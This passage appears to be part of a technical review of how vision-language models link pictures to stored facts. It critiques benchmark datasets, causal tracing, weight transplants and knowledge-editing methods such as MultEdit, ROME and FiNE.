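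To isolate $l$, the experimenter has to fix the other three quantities. For the Space Needle, the experimenter first shows the model the photograph and asks what the building is. Keeping only entities that the model names correctly sets $r$ to 1. The experimenter then asks in text, "Which city is the Space Needle in?" Keeping only facts that the model gets right sets $k$ to 1. Finally, the experimenter asks "Which city is this building in?" with a blank image. If the model still answers "Seattle", it is guessing, and discarding such questions brings $g$ close to zero.

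The picture must also have only one possible subject. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an apple and an orange on a table. "What colour is an apple?" has one expected answer, but "What color is the object in the image?" has two, so a model that answers "orange" has not failed to recall anything. The dataset also has to record what each picture shows. Cohen and colleagues built their own set partly because existing collections of knowledge questions, such as InfoSeek, give the answer but not the entity's name, which makes it difficult to check whether a model recognizes the entity.

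Causal tracing usually measures the probability of a single token, so the first token of the answer should distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ashok and colleagues found that it often might not, because a correct and an incorrect answer can begin with the same token. When they examined the model's internals, they made the questions multiple choice, with three wrong options written by a language model, so that the first token was the letter of the chosen option. This makes the measurement cleaner but gives random guessing a one-in-four chance of being right.

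### VQA-Constraints

VQA-Constraints, the dataset that Basu and colleagues built for their tracing method, includes annotations that ordinary benchmarks lack. They treat a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. Besides a visual constraint, which refers to the image, a question can have a textual constraint, words that narrow the possible answers without referring to the image. In "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?", asked about a photograph of Christopher Nolan, "this director" is the visual constraint and "2006" is the textual one.

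About 5,000 of the questions are the OK-VQA test questions, with their original pictures. Another 1,500 come from WikiMovies, a text-only collection about films. Basu and colleagues searched Bing for each director's name, downloaded a picture and checked that it showed the right person. The remaining 1,200 come from Known, the facts that Meng and colleagues had used to trace text-only models. Basu and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a phrase such as "this building" and again found and checked a picture. Because each Known fact now has a version with a name and one with a picture, an experimenter can trace a VLM on the pictures and its text backbone on the names.

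Every WikiMovies question has the same visual constraint, "this director", so these needed no annotation. For each of the other two parts, the researchers annotated 100 examples by hand and gave them to GPT-4, which marked the constraints in the rest. They then checked GPT-4's marks and corrected the errors. Most questions have only a visual constraint. Another 650 have both kinds, 150 from OK-VQA and 500 from the film questions.

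The size of the dataset is uncertain. Basu and colleagues report 9,700 questions with a single constraint, but the three parts add up to 7,700. Adding the 650 questions with two constraints brings the total to only 8,350. The conference abstract, which promises a public release of the data, repeats the figure of 9,700, as do the slides for the talk, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models*. An error in one digit would explain the gap of exactly 2,000 between 9,700 and 7,700, but neither the paper nor the slides show which figure is wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference to a trace averaged over thousands of questions, but anyone comparing results on "the full set" should first count the questions.

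The quality of the questions matters more. *Outside Knowledge Visual Question Answering Version 2*, a later revision of OK-VQA, concluded that 41.4% of the original dataset needed correcting and 10.6% needed removing. If the test questions are typical, more than 500 of the 5,000 in VQA-Constraints should be removed. Some OK-VQA questions don't depend on the picture at all, such as "Pigeons are also known as what?" Others require only recognition. For example, a model can answer "Which airlines is this insignia?", which is in VQA-Constraints, by naming the logo. "Why might someone go to this place?" has no single answer whose probability an experimenter could sensibly track, and "Name a movie directed by this director?" has a different correct answer for each of the director's films.

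Rewriting text questions to fit pictures caused other problems. One of the Known examples became "The capital of this city is in?", which makes no sense because cities don't have capitals. Another became "This newspaper is written in?", but the answer is visible if the picture shows the front page.

The dataset also lacks all three checks. Basu and colleagues set aside about 450 Known questions that LLaVA answered wrongly, more than a third of the Known part, for a later experiment on correcting its mistakes. They did not report whether the model had failed to recognise the subject or failed to recall the fact in any of these cases. VQA-Constraints is therefore better suited to its original purpose, locating the states that matter at the marked words, than to studying why models fail.

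### Datasets that test recognition first

Cohen and colleagues designed PopVQA to separate recognition from recall. It contains 15,395 entity-image pairs from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as (Robin Williams, spouse, Marsha Garces). They chose popular entities, measured by page views, to raise the chance that models would recognise them. Celebrities make up 63.6% of the pairs, landmarks 18%, famous paintings 14.6% and brand logos 3.8%. The researchers padded each image with black borders to make it square without distorting it, then resized it to 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5.

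They used hand-written templates to turn at least two triples for each entity into questions. The triple above becomes "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" in text, and "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" with the photograph. The two versions should have the same answer, since only the way of referring to the entity changes. Wikidata facts go out of date as people marry or have children, so the researchers accepted several answers where appropriate and released code for rebuilding the dataset from newer data.

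Before testing a model, Cohen and colleagues ask it to name the subject of each picture and keep only the pictures whose subject it names correctly. They don't filter on whether the model knows the facts. They ask each question once with the picture and once with the subject's name, then compare the accuracies, taking the text score as the model's potential. This works for measuring an average gap, but many of the remaining questions can't reveal a linking failure because the model doesn't know the answer in either form. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered fewer than half correctly even with the name in the question.

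The naming test may also exclude entities that a model recognizes. Developers often train models to decline to identify people from photographs, and such a model would fail the test on many of PopVQA's celebrities even if its internal states encoded their identities.

Venhoff and colleagues built a set of 15,000 questions from Wikipedia. They sampled images from WIT, a collection of Wikipedia pictures with their surrounding text, and used each page's title as the entity's name. GPT-4.1 identified the main entity in each picture and checked that it matched the title, to catch mismatches such as a portrait of a mayor on a page about a town. It then used the name and some of the page's text to write a factual question that did not name the entity. It also listed alternative names for the entity so that a program could check each model's identification by matching strings.

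Venhoff and colleagues' dataset also begins with a recognition test, but the comparison differs. Cohen and colleagues ask the same VLM both the picture and the name version of a question, whereas Venhoff and colleagues ask the VLM about the picture and the original language model, before visual training, about the name. In LLaVA models, visual training also changed the weights of the text backbone, so a fact the backbone lost during that training would show up as a gap between picture and text even if the model links the picture to the entity correctly. Models trained on images from the start have no earlier backbone, so both scores come from the same model.

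Their description of a finished sample lists the image, the verified names and the question, but no reference answer. They say they chose GPT-4.1 for its factual accuracy, which suggests it also supplied or judged the answers. If so, the accuracies partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1, though its errors should affect the picture and text versions about equally.

### A testbed with all three checks

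Ashok and colleagues took their pictures from image classification datasets, where each picture shows one labeled thing. They used CIFAR100 for everyday categories such as beetles and trains, Food101 for dishes, and a landmark dataset for places such as Niagara Falls. A fourth part pairs handwritten digits from MNIST with sums such as "the digit in the image + 17 =".

For the first three, Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, wrote question-answer pairs from Wikipedia text about each label and from its own knowledge. Rules then removed pairs whose answer was longer than seven words or contained the entity's name, and pairs whose question did not contain the name. The researchers kept a remaining pair only if Llama judged the answer to be unique and then answered the question correctly. They also made a second version of each question that referred to the image instead of naming the entity.

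The three checks were then run separately for each model. The model had to name the object in the picture, answer the question correctly when given both the name and the picture, and answer incorrectly when the question left out the name and the picture was uninformative. The third check used a black image, a white image, random pixels, and no image or an empty one, with the model's most common response taken as its answer. Of the four datasets, only this one tests for guessing.

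The number of datapoints left after filtering varies widely. GPT-4o has 1,536 from CIFAR100, whereas the smaller InstructBLIP model has 73 from CIFAR100 and none from the landmarks. The researchers dropped the three combinations of model and dataset with fewer than 100 datapoints, and the other 25 average 791. Their appendix also gives an average of 955, which its own counts don't support. The datapoints cover fewer distinct facts, because the researchers paired each question with five different images of the same entity before filtering. The 359 landmark datapoints for one LLaVA model could come from as few as 72 questions.

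| Dataset | Pictures and facts | Size | Who wrote and checked the questions | Checks on each model | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Constraints, by Basu and colleagues | OK-VQA, WikiMovies, Known; many pictures from Bing | 9,700 stated, 7,700 by its parts; 650 with two constraints | Existing questions; GPT-4 marked constraints and the team corrected them | None built in | Which states at the marked words affect the answer |
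| PopVQA, by Cohen and colleagues | Wikidata | 15,395 entity-image pairs, at least two questions each | Hand-written templates | Names the entity | How much accuracy one model loses when a picture replaces the name |
| Wikipedia set, by Venhoff and colleagues | Wikipedia images and pages | 15,000 questions, 1,000 used per model | GPT-4.1 | Names the entity | Whether a VLM recalls less than its original text backbone |
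| Testbed, by Ashok and colleagues | Three classification datasets with Wikipedia; digits with sums | 791 datapoints on average per model and source | Llama-3.1-8B; three people judged 99 questions | Names the entity, knows the fact, fails without the picture | How often a model fails to link what it recognises and knows |

Visual-Counterfact and WHOOPS-AHA! test which source a model follows when a picture contradicts what it learned in training. If a model is asked the colour of a blue strawberry in a photograph, the answer "blue" must come from the picture, while "red" probably comes from memory, so a single response indicates the source without a separate test of each. However, "red" may also mean that the model processed the colour poorly, and "blue" does not mean that it lacks the fact about strawberries. Asking about an ordinary strawberry as well would help with the first problem,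 and asking in text alone would help with the second. The conflicts also concern general knowledge about kinds of things, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can retrieve a fact about one particular building.

### Clues in the picture and in the name

In PopVQA, Cohen and colleagues noticed an athlete's French team shirt, which reveals the athlete's native language but not their identity. This example is a good test for all of these designs. Cohen and colleagues had already removed questions whose answers are visible in any picture of the subject, such as eye colour, but they acknowledge that they could not remove every question that a particular photograph happens to answer. The recognition test doesn't solve this problem, because a model may correctly name the player and still take the language from the shirt.

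Such clues raise the score with pictures and so hide part of the gap the researchers wanted to measure. Cohen and colleagues found that accuracy for some entities was higher with the picture than with the name, as one would expect from such clues. If the model also knew the fact, the clue's effect would go unnoticed.

The check with an uninformative image in the testbed of Ashok and colleagues would not detect a model that uses the player's shirt as a clue, since random pixels don't include a shirt. Their knowledge check could add to the problem because it supplies the picture along with the name, so a model that has never learned the player's language could pass by using the shirt. There is some evidence that this happens. When the researchers later gave the models the name with an uninformative image, the average score was 84.7%, although the models had answered all of these questions correctly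 with the real picture. Some of the drop may come from the strange images themselves, which could disrupt a model that knows the fact. Asking the knowledge question in text alone would have been a stricter test.

To test whether the model relies on the shirt, an experimenter would have to show an unknown player in the same shirt, or the same player in a plain one. If the model still answers "French" for the stranger, the answer came from the shirt. None of the four datasets includes such pictures, but the repainting tools that Wang and colleagues used to edit single objects could produce them.

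Names contain clues too. A language model with no knowledge of a particular athlete may still guess their native language from a French surname, and the Gateway of India is easy to place in a country. These clues favour the text version of a question, so the picture version looks worse than it should even if the model links pictures to facts perfectly. A question about the year a building opened avoids both problems, because the year usually can't be guessed from the name or the photograph. Questions about countries and languages are the most prone to these problems, and they are common in these datasets because they are easy to write.

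### Questions written by a model

Template questions, such as those in PopVQA, are dull, but each is based on a recorded fact. Language models write more varied questions but also introduce a wider range of errors. For the entity "television", Ashok and colleagues give the sample question "What is the title of a book about the invention of the television?" Llama judged the answer unique, but there must be several such books. For "road", one sample question is about which road reaches the North Slope of Alaska. The answer is the Dalton Highway, but the picture shows some other road, or no road in particular. A model that fails this question with the picture has not failed to link an entity to its fact, because the fact is about a different road.

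Three of the researchers judged 33 questions from each of the three sources for relevance and correctness. They describe their agreement as substantial, but their detailed results only partly support this. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On whether the answer was correct, kappa was 0.65 for landmarks, 0.38 for food and only 0.17 for CIFAR100. The combined figures for all three sources are nearly identical to those for landmarks alone and can't be right. Because the samples are equal in size, the combined rate of full agreement on relevance should be the average of the three, about 88%, but the table gives 93.94%.

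Kappa can be low when nearly every item is good, since annotators who usually say yes will often agree by chance. The annotators did rate most of the answers as correct, from 89% for food to 93% for CIFAR100, but they thought roughly one in ten was wrong. Requiring each tested model to give the stored answer should remove some of these, but it will keep any mistake that the model shares with Llama.

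The landmark questions are the most useful for studying facts about a particular entity, and the annotators also agreed most on them. Tracing them separately would be safer than averaging them with questions about roads and televisions.

Venhoff and colleagues describe no human review of GPT-4.1's questions. They did audit the pictures that the recognition test rejected, using Pixtral-12B, which misidentified about 24% of them. Among 100 rejected cases, some answers were too vague, such as Jackson County for City Point, Wisconsin. Others confused similar things, such as the *RMS Mauretania* for the *SS Monterey*. For the Grand Palace Hotel, the model answered "European Union", apparently because of a flag on the building.

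Some rejections were unfair because the model had given a valid variant of the name that was missing from GPT-4.1's list. It is unclear how common this was, since the audit lists such mismatches among the most frequent problems but later describes them as infrequent. Venhoff and colleagues found no sign that any subject area was over-represented among the rejections and concluded that the exclusions were harmless. However, they didn't check whether the rejected entities were more obscure than those kept, which seems likely and matters more for a test of factual knowledge.

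### What filtering does to the comparison

PopVQA has 15,395 pictures, but LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly named the subjects of only 925 (6%), and Qwen2-VL named 3,143 (20%). Cohen and colleagues then scored each model only on the pictures whose subjects it had named correctly. This left 1,286 pictures for the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B, 844 for LLaVA-MORE with a CLIP image encoder, and 660 for LLaVA-MORE with a SigLIP image encoder. Cohen and colleagues write that the SigLIP version identified considerably more entities than the CLIP version, but their table shows the reverse.

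Filtering makes scores harder to compare between models, but it does not undermine the comparison between picture and name within one model, since both scores use the same entities. The 925 subjects that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised are presumably among the most famous, and models tend to know more facts about famous subjects. Qwen2-VL's 3,143 probably include many that are less well known.

This can change the size of the gap even if two models link equally well. Suppose each model answers correctly from the picture for half of the facts it knows. If one has a text accuracy of 60% on its own set of entities, its picture accuracy is 30%, a gap of 30 points. The other, tested on more obscure entities, has a text accuracy of 30% and a picture accuracy of 15%, a gap of 15 points. Judged only by the drop in points, the second model would seem twice as good at linking. Dividing picture accuracy by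 text accuracy gives 0.5 for both and removes this distortion. It can't remove others, for instance if pictures of obscure subjects are also harder to link.

Venhoff and colleagues gave each model questions until it had 1,000 valid ones, so all their scores have the same sample size, but the questions differ between models. Pixtral-12B misidentified 24% of the pictures, so it would need about 1,300 attempts to collect 1,000 valid questions. A weaker model needs more attempts, and its valid questions will be skewed further towards easy ones.

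Filtering on a correct text answer introduces a separate bias, because some correct answers are lucky. Imagine a model that links perfectly, knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest with a chance $g$ of being right, guessing afresh for each version of the question. The share of the questions it passed in text that it will also answer correctly from the picture is

$$\frac{k + (1-k)\,g^2}{k + (1-k)\,g}$$

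With $k = 0.5$ and $g = 0.25$, as in a multiple-choice test with four options, this is 0.85, so the filter creates an apparent linking failure of 15% in a model that has none. With open questions, where a guess might succeed one time in 20, the figure rises to 0.95. Ashok and colleagues report that performance fell by more than half when the models had to rely on the picture. The effect of lucky guesses is much too small to explain that drop, but it could account for a gap of a few points.

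The check for guessing adds slightly to the imbalance because it discards questions that a model can guess from the wording of the picture version but keeps those it can guess from the entity's name. The comparison would be fairer if the same rule applied to both versions, which would mean also testing the text question with the name replaced by a neutral phrase or an unrelated name.

Testing two models only on the entities that both recognise would ensure that they answer the same questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL, that shared set could contain at most 925 of PopVQA's 15,395 pictures. It would consist largely of subjects famous enough for the weaker model to name, so the comparison would omit the stronger model's performance on obscure ones.

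## The case that facts are retrieved in the early layers

Basu and colleagues traced LLaVA-7B by replacing the words that refer to the picture, and found the strongest effects at those words, in the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 4. They concluded that VLMs store and retrieve the information for their answers in much earlier layers than text-only models do.

### Where the effects appeared

The researchers used the Known questions to compare naming a subject with showing it in a picture. Vicuna, LLaVA's text backbone, answered the versions with names, and LLaVA answered the versions with pictures. In Vicuna, the effects came from the MLP blocks in layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when the researchers restored about five adjacent layers together. In LLaVA, restoring a single layer was enough, though restoring three adjacent layers gave more consistent traces across questions. Early attention blocks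 also had effects, but these were weaker than those of the MLP blocks when the researchers restored one layer at a time.

The early peak appeared in all three parts of VQA-Constraints. It also appeared in multimodal Phi-2, a VLM with a different, smaller text backbone, though only in traces of individual examples.

The difference between LLaVA and Vicuna is small. Both ranges lie in the first quarter of a 32-layer network, and they meet at layer 4. A five-layer window centred on layer 4 covers layers 2 to 6, so some of Vicuna's effect could come from layers inside LLaVA's range. Rewording a prompt can shift a trace by more than this. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for tracing and editing text models, reports that "The Space Needle is located in downtown" traced to layer 18 and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" to layer 14. These are single prompts, and Basu and colleagues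 used many, but they give an idea of how precisely the method can locate a fact.

LLaVA's window may be smaller than Vicuna's because less information had to be restored, so Basu and colleagues' inference that LLaVA uses less parametric memory does not necessarily follow. In Vicuna, the method presumably replaces one landmark's name with another, so the restoration has to recover which landmark was named, whereas in LLaVA the picture still shows it.

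The traces differed for questions that also had a textual constraint, such as "2006" in a question about a director's films. At the constraint's words, effects appeared only with windows of at least six layers, and they extended across early and middle layers in both MLP and attention blocks. The researchers infer that meeting two constraints takes more parametric memory. However, if the corrupted run has lost both the director and the year, restoring the state at "2006" does not recover the director, so one would expect weak effects from small windows wherever the model stores its facts.

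### From an effect to a storage site

The step from these traces to the claim that LLaVA stores facts in its early MLP blocks needs four premises:

1. Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" stops the model from retrieving the fact about the tower in the picture.
2. Restoring the outputs of the early MLP blocks at those words raises the probability of "Seattle".
3. The restored outputs have this effect because they carry the fact that the tower is in Seattle.
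4. If a block's output carries the fact, the block's weights store it.

The experiment measures the rise in probability directly, and the replacement plausibly works as intended. The weakest premise is that the restored outputs contain the fact, because they could restore only the reference to the picture. Attention in later layers could then retrieve the tower's identity from the intact visual tokens, and a later block could supply "Seattle" even if the early blocks had supplied nothing about the city. This alternative is an inference from the published design, and Basu and colleagues ran no test that would rule it out.

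The paper's own results give this some support. The early peak also appeared in the OK-VQA part of the dataset, which includes questions such as "What flavor is this pastry?" A model can often answer such a question from the image, without a stored fact about a particular entity. The questions in all three parts contain a phrase that refers to the image, such as "this pastry."

Early retrieval is also plausible. If attention in the first layer brought the tower's identity to the word "building", the next few MLP blocks could add facts about the tower there, as they do at the end of a name in text-only models. Venhoff and colleagues found no early site at the image tokens of LLaVA models, which suggests the identity is not yet in a form those blocks can use, though they did not trace the word "building" separately.

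### Keeping the words and swapping the picture

A better test would keep the words "this building" in both runs and change the picture. The reference would then be the same in both, so restoring it could not bring the answer back.

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, ran this kind of trace on questions about people. They used a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on personal profiles to connect a face with facts such as where the person lived. In the clean run, they showed the model a face and asked, "Where does this person live?" In the corrupted run, they asked the same question about someone else's face. They also ran a text-only trace in which the question named the person and the corrupted run changed the name. They measured the log-probability of the whole answer because an answer such as a city can take several tokens.

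When the question named the person, restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect at the name, in layers 0 to 5. When the question showed the person, the largest effect was at the visual tokens, in layers 7 to 12. Basu and colleagues had found the reverse, with effects in earlier layers for pictures than for names. Their method could not have found the effect at the visual tokens, because it leaves those tokens identical in both runs.

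Ko and colleagues suggest that a name can act early because its spelling already identifies the person, whereas the model has to combine information from many visual tokens before a face can affect the answer. Their result doesn't settle where LLaVA retrieves facts about landmarks, because the model learned the profiles through fine-tuning and facts from its original training could be elsewhere. Their test is still the more direct one of retrieval from a picture, because the corruption removes the subject's identity without changing the question.

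### Storing a fact and passing it on

Even if a restored output carries the fact, the model may not store the fact in the block that produced that output. A block has a causal effect on the answer if changing its output changes the answer, but it stores a fact only if its weights supply the link between the subject and the attribute. For example, a block could have a causal effect without storing the fact if it received "Seattle" from a lower layer and passed it on in another form.

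Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that activation patching cannot show whether a component extracted information or forwarded it, because replacing a state overwrites everything that earlier layers put there. Restoring only the output of an MLP block, as Basu and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because that output depends on what the block received.

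Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four text-only models on invented facts about films and actors, then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights substituted at chosen token positions. Substituting them at the first entity's name and at the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while substituting them at all other positions recovered almost none. In some cases, either of the two positions alone was enough. A model can therefore retrieve a fact at the end of the prompt, using MLP blocks in its final layers, even if it added nothing relevant when it processed the name. Facts of this kind may not be stored in a single place.

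Ko and colleagues applied a similar test to their VLM. They copied weights from the fine-tuned model into one that had never seen the profiles, and measured the gain in the score $S$, the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta(m, N) = \mathbb{E}\left[S_{\text{transplanted}}(m, N) - S_{\text{original}}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the block type, MLP or attention, and the transplant covers layers 0 to $N$. Copying only the MLP weights achieved about 79% of the gain from copying both types, and copying only the attention weights achieved 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the blocks must hold overlapping information. As the researchers extended the MLP transplant upwards, layers 8 to 15 added the most, a range that partly overlaps layers 7 to 12 in their trace.

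This is better evidence of storage than a trace can give, but it has limits. Fine-tuning may have taught the model both the faces and the facts about them, and a transplant would move both. The layer-by-layer gains also depend on the order of transplanting, since each layer's gain is only what it adds to the layers below. The test also requires a second model that lacks the facts but is otherwise nearly identical. Researchers can make such a pair by fine-tuning, but LLaVA has no such counterpart for facts it had already learned, such as where the Space Needle is.

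### MultEdit

Basu and colleagues also tested their conclusion by editing the layers that their traces had identified. If the early MLP blocks store facts, changing their weights should change the model's answers. Their method, MultEdit, alters one MLP block. It changes only the block's second matrix, $W$, which produces the vector that the block adds to the state. MultEdit treats $W$ as a memory that maps inputs (keys) to outputs (values).

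The edit has three steps. The researchers run the picture and question through the model and record the vector $k$ that enters $W$ at the last token of the visual constraint, such as "building". They then use gradient descent to search for an output $z^*$ at that position that makes the desired answer likely. Finally, they choose new weights that map $k$ close to $z^*$ without moving far from the old weights $W'$:

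$$W^* = \arg\min_W \; \|Wk - z^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2$$

This problem has an exact solution, so the last step needs no further training:

$$W^* = (\lambda W' + z^* k^\top)(\lambda I + k k^\top)^{-1}$$

Rearranging the solution makes the effect of the edit easier to see:

$$W^* = W' + \frac{(z^* - W'k)\,k^\top}{\|k\|^2 + \lambda}$$

For any input $q$, the edited matrix adds the same correction, $z^* - W'k$, scaled by $k \cdot q / (\|k\|^2 + \lambda)$. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so unless $k$ is very short, the edited question receives nearly the whole correction. An input of the same length as $k$ with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it receives about 90% of the correction, and an input at right angles to $k$ receives none.

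On about 450 Known questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, MultEdit raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 when the question was paraphrased. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. When MultEdit was used to insert facts about rare landmarks from another dataset, Encyclopedic VQA, the probability of the correct answer reached 0.83, or 0.79 for paraphrases, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%. Two versions of ordinary fine-tuning did more damage to unrelated answers. Among the early layers, editing layer 2 worked best.

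These results show that changing one early matrix can change the answer, but not whether the edit attached the new answer to the pictured building or to the word "building". That depends on what the key contains. By layer 2, the state at "building" may still mostly represent the word itself. If so, a photograph of a different building would produce a very similar key, most of the correction would apply to it, and the model would give the same answer.

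The unrelated questions came from OK-VQA and the film questions, so they would mostly differ from the edited ones in both wording and picture, and are unlikely to reveal this problem. A better test could use the two Encyclopedic VQA examples that ask "In which country is this house located?" about different houses. An experimenter could edit the answer for one house and then ask about the other. If the second answer didn't change, the edit would depend on the picture, which would be good evidence that information about the house had reached the word "house" by layer 2. Basu and colleagues don't report such a test.

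### Whether an edit can confirm a trace

Basu and colleagues also edited middle and later layers, which worked less well than editing early ones but still had a substantial effect. They note that earlier research on text-only models had found something similar.

The timing of information transfer could explain the decline with depth. According to the same study, attention in LLaVA's layers 16 and 17 does most to carry information from the referring words to the end of the prompt. An edit at the referring words in layer 2 can affect everything that attention later carries from them, but an edit in layer 25 comes after most of the transfer. Edits at these words should therefore become less effective with depth, wherever the model stores the fact.

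The earlier research, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), separately traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a text-only model with 28 layers, completed correctly. It then edited each fact at several layers with ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues had designed from their own traces. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects for that fact.

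Tracing effects did not reliably predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer when the subject was noisy, as it is in a trace. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing effects explained at most another 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

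The percentages for ROME partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. For the same reason, an edit's success at the traced layer does little to confirm the trace. Many of the facts were traced to layers outside 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change, and the edits still worked.

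Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to. An edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still think causal tracing shows where a model's states carry information about a fact. But they argue that finding the best place to change the model's answer is a different question, so editing experiments may add no evidence about a fact's location.

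Later work has complicated this result without overturning it. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that confirmed it in more models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared traces with edits in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits continued to work in layers where the tracing effects had fallen. These results are averages over facts, so the high correlation in LLaDA doesn't mean that tracing an individual fact would show where to edit it.

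Ko and colleagues obtained a more favourable result when they used tracing to choose which layers to change to remove facts. They changed only the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects, and added a training objective that preserved the model's descriptions of the images. In LLaVA, the share of correct answers about the people to be forgotten fell from 72% to 46%, while correct answers about other people fell from 71.1% to 63.5%. With the same forgetting objective but without the layer restriction or the added objective, the figures were 54% and 61.2%. Some of the improvement may come from the added objective rather than the choice of layers.

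In VLMs, researchers have also used tracing to justify editing quite different layers. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, cite an earlier tracing study that found the main effects in the middle and late layers. Their method therefore considers only the second half of the network and picks the layers there that most increase the probability of the new answer. They report that it outperforms existing editing methods. MultEdit changes layer 2 and also works, so successful edits cannot show which tracing result is right.

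### Facts or patterns of words

The case for early storage also depends on MLP blocks storing facts. Some researchers have traced individual facts to a few "knowledge neurons", which are single units inside these blocks. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on text-only models in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* and called it an oversimplification at best.

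The same localisation method also finds neurons linked to grammar. In BERT, an early language model, "this" and "that" shared one important neuron, and "these" and "those" shared another. Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of singular and plural words, much as suppressing a knowledge neuron changes the probability of a fact. Finding a knowledge neuron therefore doesn't show that a model stores knowledge in a special way.

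They then tested whether ROME edits carried over to related prompts. A model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". A model edited to change what a dentist treats should give the same answer for "toothache" and "tooth pain". The edits often failed these tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that the MLP weights store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words follow which, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

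The grammar result is the weaker half of their argument, since one set of weights could hold both grammar and facts. The consistency failures matter more for MultEdit. Basu and colleagues tested it on paraphrases, which keep the same subject and answer, but didn't test whether the model could use the new fact in reverse or draw a conclusion from it. An edit that only strengthened a link between a phrase and an answer could pass a paraphrase test. However, a model might store a fact in one direction only, so failing the reverse question is not proof that it stored no fact.

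The localisation method also affects where such neurons seem to be. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compared three methods on MiniGPT-4, an adapter model, using 90 photographs. Their own method looked for neurons whose activity changed when the researchers erased an object from the picture, and found them mainly in the middle and later layers. A second method found them mostly in early layers, and a third almost entirely in the last layer. Adding noise to the neurons from either of the first two methods often removed the object from the model's caption, so both methods were at least partly right. But the task was to name visible objects such as a bear, which requires the model to recognise the object and not to recall any other fact about it.

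### Edits that work for pictures and fail for text

If a VLM looks up facts about the Space Needle in the same store whether it sees the tower or reads its name, an edit to that store should change both answers. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, found that edits made using questions with pictures often don't carry over to text-only questions about the same facts. With SERAC, an existing editing method, LLaVA gave the new answer to 99.6% of questions with pictures but only 26.6% of text-only questions.

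That gap is the largest in the study, but it is poor evidence about where facts are stored. SERAC doesn't change the model's weights. It keeps edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to select when to apply them, so its failure shows only that the classifier didn't flag the text questions as relevant. FiNE is more informative because it changes selected neurons inside the model. Its success rate fell from 86.5% with pictures to 68.3% with text in the VLM InstructBLIP, from 92.3% to 79.8% in Qwen-VL, and only from 97.0% to 92.7% in LLaVA. Edits made by ordinary fine-tuning carried over to text almost perfectly in all three models, but fine-tuning also changed many unrelated answers.

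Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to separate pathways. They ranked the neurons in each model by how strongly they promoted the answer, once for text questions and once for questions with pictures. In InstructBLIP, the two lists hardly overlapped, with an overlap score of about 0.02 for the top 1,000 neurons, compared with about 0.3 in Qwen-VL. In LLaVA, the highest-ranked neurons were mostly in deep layers for both kinds of question. This does not necessarily contradict the early sites that Basu and colleagues found, because the ranking measures only how directly a neuron favours the answer word at the last token of the prompt. A neuron in layer 2 that helps retrieve a fact for later layers to use would score low.

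They also edited the two groups of neurons one at a time. In LLaVA, changing only the text neurons produced the new answer for 65.9% of text questions and 25.8% of questions with pictures. Changing only the picture neurons produced it for 88.5% of questions with pictures and 63.9% of text questions. Each edit affected both kinds of question, which suggests that the two pathways partly overlap. Edits to the picture neurons also seem to carry over to text questions more than the reverse.

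Teaching a model to recognise something doesn't necessarily give it access to the facts about that thing either. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, edited two sizes of Qwen3-VL and one of Gemma 3 to recognise things they had misidentified, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. With most editing methods, the model named the edited picture correctly in 84% to 100% of cases. Accuracy was between 7% and 28% on further questions, such as where people play the instrument at weddings or, with no picture shown, what it looks like. In a sample of the smaller Qwen model's answers to questions with pictures, the edits corrected 23, damaged 29 and left 396 unchanged.

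Some of those answers were probably missing from the model. Before any editing, the smaller Qwen model scored only 32.4% on factual questions that named the subject in text. Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that the failures with pictures may also come from where the edits are made. Most of the methods edit the second half of the network, so the model may arrive at the right name only after the layers that could have recalled the facts. If so, fine-tuning the projector, which comes before all of those layers, should have helped, but it scored only two to five points higher than fine-tuning the last layer.

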